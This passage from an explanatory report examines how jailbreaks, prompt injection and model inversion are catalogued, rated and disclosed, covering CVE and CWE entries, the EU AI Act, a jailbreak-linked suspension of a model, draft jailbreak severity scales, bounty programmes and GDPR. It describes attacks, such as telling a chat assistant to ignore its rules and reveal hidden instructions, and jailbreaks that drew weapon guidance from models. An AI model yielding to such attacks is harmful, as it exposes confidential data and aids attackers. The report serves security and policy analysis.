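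Some of these reasons would apply to inversion too, since a classifier under attack also behaves as expected and no patch removes the vulnerability completely. Under the CVE Program's rules, the lack of a fix isn't a reason to refuse a number in either case. The reason about the user's own session best separates the two attacks. A customer who jailbreaks the chatbot gets text that they asked for, and any victim is outside the system, but an attacker who reconstructs an employee's face takes something from a person whose data the bank was responsible for protecting.

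In October 2023, Google published criteria for AI bug reports that made this distinction explicit. It excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session but accepted training-data extraction that reveals sensitive, non-public information. Extraction of public or harmless data was out of scope. Prompt injection qualified if, for example, it changed a victim's account without the victim seeing it.

Those criteria don't fit classifier inversion very well. Google described the attack as reconstructing verbatim training examples, but inversion usually produces a likeness rather than an exact photograph. A recognisable face might fall outside that wording even though it reveals private information. Google also gave "membership inference" as another name for training-data extraction, although researchers normally treat them as different attacks. With terms this loose, it's hard to tell from a count of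 policy mentions which attacks a vendor meant.

Commercial interests probably matter as well. Google said it gives high priority to protecting models because they contain valuable intellectual property, which helps explain why vendors widely accept model extraction as a vulnerability. Vendors also have reason to fear large numbers of jailbreak reports, many of them describing variations on the same technique. Some vendors have separate programmes for jailbreaks, so a company that excludes them from its ordinary vulnerability policy doesn't always ignore them.

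According to Piao and colleagues, Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to state in their policies that they accepted reports of model extraction and inversion. They did so in 2023, nine years after the warfarin study.

### CVE numbers for prompt injection

Public catalogues already include prompt injection when it occurs in a particular product. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the language model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's instructions. MITRE classifies it under command injection, a family of weaknesses in ordinary software.

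CWE-1427 is mainly about how an application builds its prompts, and MITRE warns that the root cause may be a different weakness if the main concern is jailbreaking. But MITRE also lists training among the stages at which CWE-1427 can arise, for example when developers don't account for malicious inputs, so it doesn't treat the cause as entirely outside the model.

The CVE list has included such cases for some time. CVE-2024-3303, in the software development platform GitLab, let an attacker use prompt injection to get the contents of a private issue, a discussion or task that only certain users should be able to read. The flaw exposed confidential information in a named product, and GitLab could release a fix.

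CVE-2026-123653, a prompt-injection flaw, has almost everything an ordinary record contains. It lists the program, DeepSeek-Reasonix, the file and function with the flaw, the affected versions, and the version that fixes it, 2.53.0. A dependency checker could find this flaw the same way it could find the one in Django.

CVE-2026-126767 is closer to a jailbreak. A logged-in user of OpsTree REMS can tell its chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. This meets NIST's definition of a jailbreak because the user gets around restrictions on the model's output with ordinary messages. VulnCheck, the CNA that assigned the number, recorded the flaw as prompt injection with a low impact on confidentiality. If the same user had persuaded the assistant to write a scam message instead, no confidential information would have leaked and the case for a CVE number would have been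 much weaker.

CWE-1426, another entry in MITRE's catalogue, may describe jailbreaks better. It covers products that don't adequately check a generative model's output against the intended security, content or privacy policy. The bank's application would arguably have this weakness if it showed customers the chatbot's answers without an output filter. CWE-1426 is in the list *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which has 17 weaknesses in version 4.20 of the catalogue, from April 2026. None of them is specific to model inversion. A missing login on the scoring API would come under CWE-862, the general entry for missing authorisation, but that entry wouldn't describe what the scores reveal.

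MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses behind them. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) considers it unclear whether the CVE Program is ready to record AI-related vulnerabilities adequately.

### Where taxonomies and the EU AI Act place the attacks

A taxonomy of attacks can include jailbreaks and inversion and still leave open whether either exploits a vulnerability. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning groups attacks by the attacker's goal. It puts data reconstruction under privacy compromise. For generative AI, it adds misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions on how people may use a system, and it puts jailbreaks under that goal.

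MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used against AI systems, lists model inversion under exfiltration, with other ways of taking data out of a system. It lists jailbreaks under privilege escalation and defence evasion. Calling a jailbreak privilege escalation likens the model to a computer account that has gained extra permissions, but a bank customer who gets a prohibited answer may have no more access to the bank's data than before.

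OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The same list puts leaks of training data under sensitive information disclosure. OWASP also has a draft list for machine learning in general, which includes model inversion.

This choice of terms can cause confusion when someone reports a jailbreak. Piao and colleagues found that the bug bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd had built OWASP's list for language models into the categories researchers choose from. A researcher might therefore file a jailbreak as prompt injection. Most of the policies that mention prompt injection accept it, but the vendor might still reject the report as a jailbreak.

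The legal duties in the EU AI Act don't depend on CVE numbers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against "AI specific vulnerabilities", including data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and confidentiality attacks.

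Inversion fits easily under confidentiality attacks. Article 15 doesn't name jailbreaks, but they might count as inputs designed to make a model err. They might also count as attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's outputs, though a customer whom the bank allows to use its chatbot is arguably not unauthorised.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026, the starting date that older pages often give. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A chatbot that only answers customers' questions would probably not be high-risk, but one that decided on their loans would be.

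## How jailbreak reports are rated, disclosed and acted on

A jailbreak can have serious consequences without getting a CVE number. In June 2026, a report of one led the US government to use export controls against an AI model for the first time, three days after the model's release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

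Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had too. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict who can receive or use a technology. The order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, that included Anthropic staff who weren't US citizens. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

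On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had retrained a classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The dispute over how serious it was

Anthropic first described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the evidence for it was only verbal. The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted because Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Officials presumably worried that the technique might work on more dangerous tasks than the researchers had tried, and that foreign hackers could use it while the argument continued.

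After reviewing the report, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The report also demonstrated how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could produce that demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the Amazon researchers may not have tried it on the hardest tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it ran the comparison itself and wanted its model back on the market.

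The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". However, the UK's AISI had already jailbroken Fable 5. According to Anthropic's documentation of the model, cited by CNAS, AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks with tools within days. Anthropic still said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. These claims could all be true, because safeguards can be stronger than any before them and still delay a skilled team by only a few days.

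The government and Anthropic also had no agreed scale for rating the finding. Resilient Cyber argues that a security problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so that organisations can decide what to fix first.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

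- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. It gets the top score of 4 if the output matches a domain expert's work, or makes experts much faster, and misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the right ones.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
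- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, they add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer cannot quickly block the technique, or if combining it with other open findings makes it more dangerous.

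The rule about zero capability gain would probably have settled the Amazon case. If weaker models could do everything the technique got Fable 5 to do, the finding was CJS-0, no matter how many people could reproduce it. But if the technique also worked on tasks that only Fable 5 could do, the reviewer would have to keep scoring. The rating therefore depends heavily on which tasks the reviewer tries.

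Adding the scores can also produce odd results. A public, easy technique that gives attackers a slight advantage on many tasks could score higher than one that takes months to find but gives them an expert's ability on a single target. The reviewer can raise the second jailbreak's rating, but the floor prevents them from lowering the first one's.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j library, which many Java programs use to record events. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let an attacker run code on a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text.

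Anthropic gives three versions of a hypothetical case in which somebody jailbreaks a model so that it finds the Log4Shell flaw. The model does essentially the same thing in each version, but the tools available to everyone else differ. Two versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak gives an attacker something new, so the capability gain is above zero and the reviewer goes on to score the other axes. The other version is set today, when the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0.

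Log4Shell's CVSS base score was 10.0 in 2021 and still is, because CVSS rates what an attacker can do to a vulnerable server, and an unpatched server is as exposed now as it was then. CJS measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers could already do. A company with an unpatched server should use the CVSS score, and a model developer deciding how urgently to retrain a classifier should use the CJS score.

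### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the company had helped to write the framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

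The reviewer gives a jailbreak four ratings from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each scale:

| Rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as those of the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Someone with a lot of expertise has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
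| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

The ratings for gain and scope describe severity, and those for deployment and discovery describe likelihood. The reviewer combines them into an overall rating from low to critical, and capability gain sets both a lower and an upper limit on the result. A jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, but the developer should deal with it through usage policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

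Suppose a jailbroken model helps someone overload a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the capability gain is zero unless the model's attack is better than the ones for sale. The existing alternatives also include AI models with weaker safeguards, so one company's poor safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak in another company's model. If researchers jailbroke two equally capable models, and each jailbroken model counted as an existing tool, both jailbreaks could get a zero even though attackers had gained an ability they lacked a month earlier. Reviewers would need a rule about whether to count jailbroken models as existing tools.

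The discovery rating can also change suddenly. AISI's testers relied on privileged information to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol, so their techniques would probably rate close to 0. If one of those techniques appeared on a public website, its rating would rise to 3 without any change in the model.

### Comparison with other scores

CVSS calculates its score with a public formula, so two people who agree on the facts about a flaw get the same number. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* makes the case for doing the same with jailbreaks. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses its own Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), with the formula

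$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

$BV$ is the share of vendors affected, $BM$ is the share of models affected, $RT$ is the share of prohibited subjects that someone can adapt the technique to, and $FD$ is fidelity, which measures how fully the answers contain the prohibited material. In an example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique scores 6.95 when it works on 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has a fidelity of 80%.

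With the same vendors and models, a jailbreak that worked only on Fable 5 would score at most 6.65, even if it worked perfectly on every subject. If nobody could adapt it to a second subject, $RT$ would be 0 and it could score at most 3.65. The formula has no term for what attackers could already do without the jailbreak. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes 0DIN's tests, which cover illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. A technique that got several models to recite a copyrighted novel could therefore score highly on JEF and still be rated CJS-0.

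The two cyber scales don't cover chemical or biological weapons, although developers worry at least as much about universal jailbreaks in those areas. A reviewer could apply the scales' method there, but would need different experts and a different baseline, since no scanner reports which steps in making a weapon are already easy to find.

These jailbreak scores all take little account of what a deployed model can access. If a jailbreak makes the bank's chatbot reveal other customers' balances, the bank has a serious data leak, but the capability gain in Anthropic's sense can still be zero because the model is no better at hacking. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone.

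CVSS handles this better because it rates the effect on confidentiality, and its optional environmental metrics let an organisation adjust a score for its own systems. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System project starts from a CVSS score and then accounts for features of an AI agent that could make a flaw worse, such as autonomy and access to tools. That suits the bank's leak but not a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text, which has no CVSS score to start from.

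CNAS proposed four axes in June. Three overlap with those of Anthropic and the Forum: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it could spread. The fourth is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or throughout a long task that the model carries out with tools. AISI needed days to get from a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5 in a single exchange to one that worked throughout a long task, so depth would have distinguished two findings that a measure of breadth alone might treat as the same.

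CNAS also wants someone other than the developer to make the assessment. It recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency collect reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. Depending on the results, the government might then ask the developer to block the technique, limit access to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. If a jailbreak exposed a new way to attack power grids, officials could also help grid operators strengthen their systems.

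### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Developers currently grade most reports themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this gives developers a reason to play down what outsiders find, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Barton-Cooper works for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Both would benefit from better access, but they know the existing reporting channels from experience.

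Researchers found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run programmes that pay bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit the finding without seeing the grading criteria. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones".

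These terms are a particular problem when a technique works on several companies' models. A researcher who reports it to OpenAI may not be allowed to warn Anthropic, so Anthropic's model can stay exposed after OpenAI has fixed its own.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, launched after the suspension, is much more open. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can tell other affected vendors, and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's programmes to outside pressure, since chemical and biological jailbreaks are hardly less dangerous. Secrecy may be easier to justify for those subjects, though, because defenders can't fix the chemistry of a nerve agent as they can a reported software flaw.

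Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after emailing SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

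Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may prefer not to acknowledge jailbreak reports, because a record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unacknowledged.

### What a researcher can publish after a fix

In ordinary software security, a researcher usually gives the vendor a few months to repair a flaw before publishing it. If a flaw affects several vendors, the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that has handled such reports since 1988, can coordinate their repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at once, and publish statistics on each developer's response times. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities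 released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, although developers can still ignore the reports.

Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their grading criteria, let independent experts hear appeals, accept reports year-round and share jailbreaks with one another. They also want non-disclosure agreements that allow researchers to warn governments and other affected developers.

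The software disclosure model fits jailbreaks imperfectly because it relies on a fix that closes the flaw. After Django's developers released version 5.2.8, publishing the flaw gave attackers little help against anyone who had installed the update. But when a developer trains a classifier to block a jailbreak, a published description still gives attackers a starting point for variants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly allow for this. They would let researchers describe their work after a fix, but only in general terms, and would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret. This makes it harder for outsiders to check a claim, but seems reasonable for the most dangerous subjects.

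A developer also has to decide how fast to respond. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already being used to cripple a power grid, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It has also promised to staff its main reporting channels around the clock and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic itself would judge how severe a jailbreak is.

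### Rating an inversion attack

No severity scale for model inversion appears to be in general use. CJS and the Forum's framework cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. JEF's closest category is copyright, which overlaps with training-data extraction but doesn't measure harm to the people described in the data. CVSS can record that a flaw in an API exposes confidential information, but its ratings of none, low and high can't record how recognisable a reconstructed face is, such as when six out of ten judges recognise it.

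A useful scale would include how many people an attack exposes, how accurate and sensitive the recovered information is, and what access the attacker needs. It would also need an equivalent of capability gain, meaning how much more the attacker learns with the model than without it. Jayaraman and Evans effectively measured this when they compared attacks with imputation, and they found that the gain depended on how much data the attacker already had. The same model could therefore deserve a low rating if the attacker is a census office that already holds extensive data, and a high one if the attacker is a stranger.

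### Data protection law

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies to information about an identifiable person but not to anonymous information. It has no severity score for models, but a company has to know whether the law covers its model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

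The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must judge both likelihoods by considering all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The attacks that the Board wants them to consider include membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and the regurgitation of training data.

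"Insignificant" has no numerical threshold, and whether a risk is insignificant depends on who can access the model. If only a few of the bank's employees can query a model, fewer attacks are reasonably likely than if anyone can download it. The bank's tests of its own models would therefore be legal evidence as well as technical results. In July 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, likewise recommended that developers test whether attacks can recover personal data before treating a model as anonymous.

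The bank's face classifier would have trouble meeting the standard even if it resisted inversion well. The Board considers that a model cannot be anonymous if it is designed to provide personal data about people in its training set, and the classifier is designed to match faces to named employees. The chatbot has a better chance because it doesn't need to reproduce anything about a particular customer. But if a tester extracts one customer's account number, the bank can hardly claim that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant.

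The Board's conditions concern the people whose data trained a model, so an accurate guess from the warfarin model about the genotype of a patient outside the study wouldn't count against that model's anonymity. However, anyone who makes such a guess about a named patient is handling personal data and needs a legal basis.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people. The reasoning may matter for model weights, though the case wasn't about AI. A hospital that still has its patient records could link a model's output to a patient more easily than a company that received only the model.

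If a model isn't anonymous, the company using it has the GDPR's usual duties, including keeping the data secure. An outsider who reconstructs an employee's face from the bank's classifier may therefore have caused a personal data breach. The bank would have to notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to the employee was high, the bank would also have to tell her. A jailbreak that only produces a fake fraud message creates no such duty.

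The Board's opinion also covers models trained unlawfully on personal data. Authorities can fine the developer, restrict the model's use, or order the deletion of the dataset or even the model. But if the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, and the unlawful training doesn't make that use unlawful. This gives the developer a strong reason to report that inversion failed, so authorities should check which attacks the developer tried and how much access the simulated attacker had.
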